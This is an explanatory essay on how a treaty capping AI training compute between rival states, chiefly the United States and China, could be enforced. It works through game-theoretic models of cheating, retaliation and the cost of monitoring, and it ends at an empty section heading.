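# Enforcing a treaty that caps AI training among rival states: payments, penalties and the incentives to cheat

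## The treaty and its enforcement problem

A training cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that developers may use to train AI systems. States would adopt it by treaty, apply it to companies and government laboratories on their own territory, and check that the other parties were doing the same. Researchers have been drafting such treaties since 2023. Most of the drafters fear that developers will build systems they cannot control, and some also worry about what a state with a large lead in AI could do to the others. Above all, a cap would have to bind two rivals, the United States and China. No court or world government could force either to comply, so the cap would last only as long as both thought it worth keeping. Inspections, payments and penalties can all give them more reason to keep it, but each has drawbacks and can fail.

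### What a cap limits

Developers train a model by feeding data through a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and repeatedly correcting those numbers to improve the output. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. A cap sets the most FLOP that one training run may use.

That total depends on how many chips the developer runs, how fast they are and for how long, so doing the same training run on fewer chips for longer does not bring it under the limit. A leading AI chip of 2023 managed roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in several drafts, would take one chip about 63 years, but a state with a thousand hidden chips could finish it in about 23 days.

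Treaty proposals usually limit computing power because inspectors can count it. A treaty could in principle limit data, talent or algorithms, which also drive AI progress, but a new algorithm is harder to track because it can be sent by email. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development takes thousands of them. Verification is also easier because only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and because the largest data centers draw as much electricity as a whole power plant produces.

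The weakness of a FLOP limit is that it restricts a model's capabilities, which the drafters care about, only indirectly. Algorithms improve, so each year a developer can train a more capable model with the same 10²⁴ operations.

A cap can be a fixed ceiling, a rising ceiling or a pause. A fixed ceiling keeps the permitted total the same until the parties change it. A rising ceiling goes up on a schedule or by joint decision, so development continues at a pace the parties have chosen. A pause stops all capability training, though developers may still run finished models and do safety research. During a pause, any large training run is a breach, and inspectors mainly have to tell training apart from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Under either kind of ceiling, they must also establish the size of each permitted run and whether a developer has passed off one large run as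 several small ones. Each increase in a rising ceiling also reopens the argument over who gains from it.

### Three proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest and shortest of the three main drafts. It borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, for both military and civilian purposes, and would regulate those above 10²¹. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that recommends the same starting ceiling, argues that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. Each state would declare the locations of its large concentrations of chips and negotiate a procedure for admitting independent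 evaluators. The enforcement provisions are thin. Parties would take "appropriate measures", negotiate in good faith over an international agency, and report suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both hold a veto.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at every mental task, as a likely cause of human extinction. Their proposed agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, potentially decades. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10²² would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low. By the figures they cite, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, were trained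 with about four and five times that amount, respectively. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each of the two could verify the other's compliance by its own means. Because better algorithms erode the FLOP limit, the coalition would also restrict research into them, which addresses the problem more directly than an annual review does. Penalties would range from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project, and the coalition would press reluctant states to join. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

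The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026 in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan combines all the forms of cap. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial digest, the United States and China first declare their chips and stop all new training. Training then resumes under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The ceiling limits capabilities rather than FLOP, but the plan still depends on control over chips, through joint supervision of new production, a shared register of existing chips, and audited data centers to hold all of these chips. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according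 to Astral Codex Ten, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a similar figure in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), saying that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centers built under it. The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%.

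Drafters disagree on where to set the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists one that would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and set a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another defines its limits by risk and gives no figure. Drafters also disagree on how long a cap should last, which matters more for enforcement. Plan A takes a long pause seriously but favors using the time to develop and study stronger systems while the deal holds, mainly on the expectation that a pause would collapse into another race within a decade or so. A reader who thinks rivals can keep a cap in place for thirty years has reason to side with MIRI on this point, whatever the merits of either plan as safety policy.

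### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has publicly accepted an international cap on AI training. The United States and China have discussed AI at the highest level since September and have agreed on ways to communicate.

Just before those talks, leaders of several of the largest AI companies spoke publicly in favor of slowing development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes weeks of growing demands for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington on September 25. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they would speed up work on military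 crisis communications. They made no binding agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The fullest account is a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later. The understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not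 limit how large a system either country may train.

In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. No cap exists at present, but an incident channel would be useful under one because a state that suspects a breach needs someone to call.

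### The incentive to cheat

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes the idea from Scott Barrett, who argued in 2003 that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make both joining and complying worthwhile for each state. Gan asks whether a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower can meet the same condition.

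Gan's model is a game between two states. Each either complies with the treaty by keeping its program paused or breaches it by advancing the program. A state's payoff is C if both comply, T if it alone breaches, R if both breach, and S if it complies while the other breaches.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | Both get C = 2.5 | State gets S = 0.6, rival gets T = 3.2 |
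| **State breaches** | State gets T = 3.2, rival gets S = 0.6 | Both get R = 1.0 |

Each state does better by breaching, whatever its rival does. Breaching is worth 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival complies, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival breaches. Both states therefore race and end up with 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever T > C > R > S.

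The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the two values underneath them. It is still useful to see how the model builds them up. Each state values its survival at 1 and control of the strategic advantage from AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and advancing costs 0.8. A state's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times what it then holds, less its costs:

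- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A state that moves from a race to a joint pause gains 1.5, with 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from money saved. A state that cheats accepts more risk and expense than under the pause because it would have all the control instead of half.

Gan treats these payoffs as totals for one review period, the round of decisions at a single public review date. A breach and its consequences all fall within that period, and the states have no later round in which to punish it. Some agreements depend on the expectation of many future rounds. Using the same four numbers for those agreements requires a different assumption, that the numbers are payoffs per period.

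### Three tests for a cap

Whatever its details, a self-enforcing cap has to pass three tests: joining must pay, complying must pay, and carrying out the punishment must pay.

Joining is worthwhile for a state if it does at least as well under the cap as it would with no agreement. In the running example, the margin is the 1.5 between C and R, so the treaty's total burden on a state, including inspections, can't exceed that. The margin depends on how the cap treats a state that is ahead. Friedman objects to Plan A on this ground in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that China would get access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes the deal attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. A deal that locked in the American lead would instead be hard for China to accept.

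Gan's formulas give rough numbers for the objection. Suppose the leader expects 60% of the control from a race instead of half. Racing is then worth 1.24 to it, a cap that preserves its lead is worth 2.86, and a cap that lets the rival draw level is worth 2.5. The leader gains from either cap, but it gains less from the second (1.26 against 1.62), and the difference goes to the rival. Now suppose the leader's government also thinks a race is no more dangerous than a pause, with a 10% chance of catastrophe in both. Its gain from a cap that lets the rival draw level shrinks to 0.24, before the cost of inspections. Disagreement about the risk may therefore harm a treaty more than disagreement about the lead. This is a current concern because Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's account of the September summit, *China, US to open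 AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

After joining, a state must still find compliance worth at least as much as a breach. Without monitoring it does not, because a breach is worth 3.2 and compliance 2.5. If the rival is certain to find the breach and restart its own program in time, the cheating state ends up in a race worth 1.0. A breach therefore gains 0.7 if the rival does not respond and loses 1.5 if it does, so the incentive to comply depends on how likely a timely response is. If an inspector finds a secret program only after it has overtaken all the others, a restart comes too late to recover the lost position. Even when a timely response is likely enough to make compliance worthwhile, the cap can fail through mistrust. Gan shows that mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because cheating is each state's best reply if it expects the other to cheat.

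Drafters tend to assume that a wronged state will strike back, so they can easily overlook the requirement that punishing a breach must leave the victim better off than tolerating it. Restarting a race is expensive and dangerous for the state that restarts. In the running example it is still the better choice, at 1.0 against 0.6 from waiting, so the threat is credible. But this depends on how much control is worth. If its value falls from 4 to 2.4 and everything else in Gan's formulas stays the same, a state still gains by breaching, because T (1.92) exceeds C (1.78). The victim, however, now does better to wait, because R drops to 0.52 while S stays at 0.6. The cheat knows this, so the threat no longer deters it. Somewhat lower stakes can therefore remove the victim's reason to respond while leaving the temptation to cheat.

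When a treaty has only two members, the state that did not cheat punishes the one that did. A treaty with more members allows collective punishment, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a penalty that several states impose jointly, such as all the other members refusing to sell chips to a state that has broken the treaty. Each state that takes part loses trade and would rather leave the punishment to the others, so every state whose help is needed must be better off taking part than staying out.

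The phrase can also mean a penalty that falls on a whole group for what one member did. If a bloc of states loses access to chips because of one secret data center, the innocent members have a reason to watch their neighbors but less reason to comply, since good behavior no longer protects them. A single penalty can be collective in both senses, for example when a coalition cuts off an entire bloc. The restart in Gan's game also resembles a group penalty, because it doubles the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, and that risk falls on countries that never trained a large model as well as on the two rivals.

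## When the threat of future retaliation deters a breach

States that trade with each other or fish the same waters deal with each other every year, so one that cheats this year can expect its partners to respond the next. A training cap would also run for years, so the fear of losing future cooperation might deter rivals from cheating. Gan expects repeated renewal of a treaty to make agreement easier for this reason, but the model covers only one review period. Repeating the game over many periods gives a simple condition for when the threat works.

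### Grim trigger

The simplest such threat is a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A state complies with the cap until any state breaches it, then races in every later period. In 1971, the economist James Friedman worked out when such threats can sustain cooperation.

Suppose that the four payoffs of the running example now arrive every period, and write δ for the discount factor. A state that always complies gets C each time, for a total of

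C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A state that breaches gets T once and then R for good, because its rival has started to race:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from an unanswered breach to a race. In the running example the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so a state that gives the next period a third of the weight of this one is patient enough to comply. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying forever is worth 25 and breaching is worth 12.2. The threat is also credible, because a state does better by racing than by waiting once its rival races.

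A government needs little patience to meet a threshold of 0.32. A period here is the time the rival needs to notice a breach and respond. A government that values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's would still meet the threshold if that took ten years, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

Politics can make a government less patient than that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American ruling party also wants to win the next election, and that its short-term choices may run against the country's long-term interest. A government may also have less future cooperation to lose because it expects the cap to collapse whatever it does, perhaps because a successor will withdraw. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the threat of retaliation no longer deters a breach once the government thinks the chance of such a collapse is above about 65%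 per period.

A known end date weakens deterrence more. In the last period, neither state has any future cooperation to protect, so both race. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Plan A, whose second pause ends in 2040, would have this problem unless the two countries still had something to lose after that date.

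This arithmetic is only an illustration, and the 0.32 figure doesn't show how patient Washington or Beijing would have to be. The four numbers include a 10% chance of catastrophe even under a pause, and that risk would now recur every period. Grim trigger is also too harsh for a real treaty, since one false alarm ends the cap for good and harms the punisher as much as the cheat. Milder punishments let cooperation resume.

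### What the folk theorem does and does not promise

Friedman's result is one of a family called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew the original version in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In the running example, a state can guarantee itself at least 1.0 per period by racing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither state can gain by changing its own strategy alone. According to the theorem, if both states are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each state more than 1.0 is the result of some equilibrium.

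Keeping the cap forever, at 2.5 each, is one such outcome, but the theorem also permits stranger ones. Suppose one state always complies while the other openly breaches in three periods out of four. The first averages 1.08 and the second 3.03. Both are above 1.0, so sufficiently patient states could be stuck with this arrangement, each afraid that any change would set off a permanent race. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the states are. The theorem therefore shows that a cap could last without an enforcer, but not whether rivals would ever reach one or on whose terms.

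Deterrence through future retaliation also rests on two assumptions that a training cap may not satisfy. Each state must see what the other did in the previous period, which a secret data center prevents. The same game must also repeat after a breach, with the victim still able to retaliate.

### When a breach is decisive

Suppose that a breach is decisive with probability q. The cheat then gains a lead so large that its rival can never answer, and it goes on receiving T in every later period. With probability 1 − q the breach is not decisive, and both states race from the next period on. A breach is now worth

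T + δ[qT + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ),

and complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − C)/[(1 − q)(T − R)] = 0.32/(1 − q).

| Chance that a breach is decisive (q) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Above 0.68 | None is high enough |

A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so above q = 0.68 no amount of patience deters a breach. A patient state gives more weight to future punishment, but also to the future gains from victory. If it weighs all periods almost equally, it compares 2.5 from complying with an average of 3.2q + 1.0(1 − q) from breaching, and the second is larger once q passes 0.68. A larger prize lowers this threshold, to 0.5 if the winner could expect 4.0 per period instead of 3.2.

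Trade and fishing agreements rarely come near this limit. A country that raises a forbidden tariff gains for a while, but its partner can still close its own market in response. A fleet that exceeds its quota lands more fish this year but cannot stop other fleets from doing the same next year. In both cases q is close to zero, and others can still retaliate after the breach. A state that breaches a training cap, however, may gain a military advantage, or a lead that grows as AI speeds up AI research, that makes retaliation impossible.

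Much of the skepticism about AI treaties rests on the belief that q is high. A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes two skeptics before arguing against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a state months behind could stay behind permanently, and that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argued that once a state has secretly built a superintelligence and switched it on, its rival cannot respond by starting to build one.

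Others doubt that a lead would be so final. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker, and other writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, q is low and ordinary retaliation may be enough to deter a breach. Nobody has measured q, and a government could be tempted to cheat without being sure that q is high. A treaty can lower q by detecting breaches early, but this requires monitoring.

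### Whether a breach tempts at all

In the scenarios so far, a state always gains by breaching a cap its rival keeps. Several researchers argue that it would not gain, because building an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for the builder too.

Gan's payoff formula, the general form of the sums behind the running example, shows how much danger the denial requires. Write Y for the value of survival, Z for the value of control, χ for a state's share of control if both pause or both race, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the chance of catastrophe when neither, one or both advance. Advancing costs c and pausing costs d. The payoffs are then

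- C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

With the running example's numbers, T equals 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8. If only p₁ rises from its original 20%, T drops below 2.5 once p₁ passes 34%. Gan assumes throughout that T exceeds C, so this is a use of the formula outside its author's range. At a risk of 36%, the game looks like this:

| | Rival complies | Rival breaches |
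|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | Both get 2.5 | State gets 0.44, rival gets 2.4 |
| **State breaches** | State gets 2.4, rival gets 0.44 | Both get 1.0 |

A state now does best to comply if its rival complies, but still does best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each if they hunt alone. Both hunters prefer the stag, and either would hunt rabbits only out of fear that the other will.

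The change removes the problem of the decisive breach, because even a cheat that was certain to escape retaliation would get 2.4 in every period, less than the 2.5 from complying. Placing a higher value on control raises the risk threshold, but in Gan's formula never above 55%. Past that point, a lone cheat has less than a 45% chance of surviving to enjoy all of the control, which is worth less than a 90% chance of enjoying half of it, however large the prize.

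The forum post, written by a philosophy teacher, uses a different model and reaches a lower threshold. It gives a joint pause a payoff of zero, victory a positive payoff and catastrophe a negative one. A lone breach is not worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k), where k is the loss from catastrophe divided by the gain from victory. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%; if the two are equal, it is 50%. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a state that breaches alone has no competitor. A commenter objected that some people might value victory as highly as they fear catastrophe, for example if they hoped that superintelligence would cure aging in their lifetime. Much of the disagreement over thresholds therefore comes from different assumptions about what leaders want.

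### The Manhattan Trap and the reply to it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the most developed argument that rivals are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They take two premises from the advocates of a race, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. From these they derive three dangers:

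- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centers before the project is finished, or to steal the results.
- A system able to defeat every military would be lethal to its own builders if they lost control. An advance fast enough to give one state such a lead would also leave the least time to develop controls.
- Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the country that set out to defend it.

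A state would have to get past all three to win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted its rival to hold back, and that a treaty would then probably not need enforcement. The prospect of war might be enough to deter a breach. The treaty could work even with far from perfect inspections, which would serve mainly to establish trust at the start.

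A stag hunt can require a great deal of trust, depending on the payoffs. If a lone racer's risk is 36%, a state in the running example should comply only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival will. If the risk is 50% whether one state races or both do, it needs to be only 33% sure. *The Manhattan Trap* gives another demanding example, in which the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Katzke and Futerman treat a Chinese success as equal to a loss of control, so a state that cares only about survival builds. By the same reasoning, the United States would hold back only if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

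The main reply is that the argument depends on how much danger governments perceive, and they may perceive much less than the researchers do. Gan describes the risks in the model as the stakes governments see, and at the 20% used in the running example, a government is still tempted to breach the treaty. Rendall and his co-authors share the fear of losing control, but they document a different mood in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, and in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but in a stag hunt this is encouraging only if Washington believes it.

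Formal models with other inputs divide in the same way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. The countries are more likely to accelerate if they think the benefits of being first exceed the risks. If they think the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, which is the assumption real governments are least likely to meet.

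Roussel and colleagues show how much the answer can vary. In their model racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and they measure the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equal rivals who think that the winner takes everything and are fairly certain how the race would go, their formulas give these outcomes:

- Below a cost of about 1.6, both race. This region contains the prisoner's dilemma.
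- Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the uncertainty about the race lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can count on winning a sprint.

Unequal rivals can face different incentives. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, it prefers to match a rival's pause at almost any level of harm from losing control. The laggard prefers to match only if that harm exceeds about 3.1 on the model's scale. In the model, the leader keeps its better odds when both sides pause, so the laggard has more to gain by not pausing.

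Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing, citing researchers' warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Most of that evidence concerns scientists and the public, and statements from Washington in 2026 suggest the opposite. A treaty cannot rely on the more worried government's view of the danger, because the less worried government is the one that may cheat. The cap still needs the threat of retaliation unless both governments see the risk as high.

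### How likely the first to breach is to win

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers AI chips with an added security processor, which could prove what a chip has been used for or stop it from doing forbidden work. In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie use probabilities to analyze when a treaty built on such chips would be stable between two rivals.

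The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. A breach starts an open race, in which the state that breached first has some head start. Keeping the treaty is better than breaching it when

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to breach wins) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie value a win at 1.5. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, and one content with its present position would put it near 1. They set the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which allows for the extra danger of a race and is roughly in line with a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so the treaty holds if the first state to breach wins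 less than 74% of the time.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If that value is 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 56%. A 33% risk of catastrophe would then bring the limit back to about 75%.

Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the treaty look safer than it is. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If defeat is worth 0.3 and the chance of winning is P, a breach is worth 0.9 × [1.5P + 0.3(1 − P)], which stays below 1 only while P is less than 68%. (The match with the 0.68 in the grim-trigger example is a coincidence.) A state that trusts its rival to be a mild victor is therefore harder to deter, because it has less to lose from defeat.

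The condition also implies that once the risk of catastrophe passes 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, even certain victory would not justify a breach. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, which does not follow from their formula. They do not believe the implication, because a state that was sure to win could slow down and spend part of its lead on safety. The same objection weakens the stag-hunt argument. A state that cheats while its rival keeps the cap has no competitor racing it, so it may face less danger than in an open race, though it still has to finish before anyone detects the breach.

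The treaty can influence the chance that the first state to breach wins. Aarne and Petrie compare two designs on this point. In one, states promise to follow the rules and their chips supply proof that they do. If the proof stops or shows a breach, the other side can abandon the limits at once, because its own chips don't enforce them. This keeps each side's odds of winning close to even. But both sides own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse of the treaty could lead to a very fast and dangerous race.

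In the other design, the chips block banned work, such as training above a set amount of computing power without passing safety checks. Changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the member states, so no state can leave immediately on its own. It could still leave by building ordinary chips, but that would be slow enough for the others to react. The danger is that a state secretly finds a way around the locks. It would then extend its lead while its rivals looked for a way to unlock their own chips, and it might refuse to sign the update that would unlock them.

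Aarne and Petrie judge that monitored promises would probably be more stable than locks for this reason. The exception would be a world in which a few hours of forbidden work could decide everything, because a response would then come too late however quickly the proof failed. In April 2025 they did not find such a world plausible. Their comparison covers only successful attempts to defeat the locks. If the locks were hard enough to break, few states would gain the head start that makes this design look dangerous.

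## How much monitoring deterrence needs

Monitored promises can deter a breach even when timely detection is far from certain; in the running example, a chance of roughly one in three is enough. Gan works out how much monitoring that takes and how much the two states would pay for it. A harder problem is that inspectors also learn things they did not come to check, so a state may refuse them even if it does not intend to cheat.

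### The game step by step

The review period in Gan's game has six steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a breach was under way.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both states race and get R.
3. If it accepts, each state pays 27m in advance, in the same units as the other payoffs.
4. Each state decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
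5. If only one state advances, inspectors may discover its project, with the same chance in every month. A finding counts only if it comes within the response window of w months.
6. A state that learns of a breach in time either restarts its own program or goes on waiting. If it restarts, both get R. If it waits, or if no finding comes in time, the cheat gets T and the victim gets S.

The way to solve such a game is to start at the end. At the last step the victim restarts, because R exceeds S. A breach is therefore a gamble, which pays 1.0 if inspectors find the project in time and 3.2 if they do not. Write D for the detection probability, the chance of a timely finding. Complying is at least as good as the gamble when

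C ≥ D × R + (1 − D) × T,

which rearranges to

D ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 = 0.32.

The payment for monitoring cancels out because a state makes it whether or not it cheats. The same fraction set the minimum discount factor under grim trigger, where a state that cheated was certain to face a race, but only in the future. Here the race would come within the same period, but only if inspectors found the breach.

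The next step converts D into an amount of monitoring. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, the chance that none arrives in w months is e^(−mw). D is therefore 1 − e^(−mw), and the condition becomes

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

In the running example, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets the window at 12 months, the time the follower would need at the start of a pause to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Dividing 0.383 by 12 gives a lower bound of 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project. Halving the window would double the bound, and the window shrinks as computing power grows.

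The upper bound comes from the follower's right to refuse and the leader's right not to propose. Each state joins only if cooperation, after the payment for monitoring, is worth at least as much as a race:

C − 27m ≥ R, so m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.056.

The lower bound is below the upper one, so a treaty is possible. Both states prefer the least monitoring that deters, since they pay for it. This amount costs each state 0.86 and leaves it a payoff of 1.64. Monitoring uses up more than half of the 1.5 that each state gains by avoiding a race. If the price per unit of monitoring rose from 27 to more than 47, the cost would exceed that gain and neither state would join.

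### Why a one-in-three chance is enough

At the lower bound, a state that cheats has a 68% chance of gaining 0.7 and a 32% chance of losing 1.5. The expected gain and expected loss are both about 0.48, so the state is indifferent between complying and cheating. A treaty would need slightly more monitoring than this to make complying the better choice.

This level of monitoring discourages breaches but would seldom stop one. A state that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Its rival might well want better odds than that, but at the price Gan assumes, better odds quickly become too expensive:

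| Chance of finding a breach in time | Findings per month | Cost to each state | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 49% | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.116 | 3.12 | −0.62 |
| 90% | 0.192 | 5.18 | −2.68 |

A state would rather race than accept a payoff below 1.0, so the most monitoring it would pay for gives slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a breach. It would pay for a 90% chance only if the price per unit of monitoring fell from 27 to below 8. Both the price of 27 and the payoffs are illustrative.

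The difference between deterring a breach and catching one matters because neither government knows exactly how tempted the other is. Suppose one of them secretly values control at 6 instead of 4. By Gan's formulas, its payoffs are C = 3.4, T = 4.8 and R = 1.6, so it complies only if the chance of detection is at least 44%. Monitoring designed for the running example would not deter it.

Two other simplifications make 0.032 a minimum. First, Gan notes that being caught late hurts a cheating government less if it discounts the future, or if a catastrophe could happen before it is caught. Second, governments in the model judge a gamble only by its average payoff, whereas a leader who enjoyed taking risks would need a higher chance of detection to be deterred. The model also assumes that every finding of cheating is true, so the states never have to deal with a false alarm.

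### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Gan treats monitoring as a cost in resources. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman regard money as the smaller problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Inspectors cost little compared with an arms race or a war, and a state could in principle admit enough of them to make cheating almost impossible to hide. But an inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn what else the base contains and how to attack it. A rival could use that knowledge in a later war or arms race.

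In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. The first can stay closed, in which case its rival has to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. Opening up makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** Monitoring must be good enough that secret arming does not pay. This sets a minimum, much like Gan's lower bound.
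- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. This sets a maximum.

If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the two states will accept, no deal can work. If spies and satellites alone provide enough monitoring, the states can do without inspections and avoid the security problem.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This holds even for a weapon that one side could build quickly and its rival could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both sides would save the cost of arming. In theory, then, a training cap could be possible even if a breach would be decisive. But the result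 also depends on monitoring being free, and in Gan's game the cost of monitoring alone rules out a high chance of detection.

In the model, even an innocent state may refuse inspectors, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state stays closed even when its rival knows it is arming, because openness would only weaken it in a conflict. They also show that the main results hold when both states can arm and inspect.

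### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

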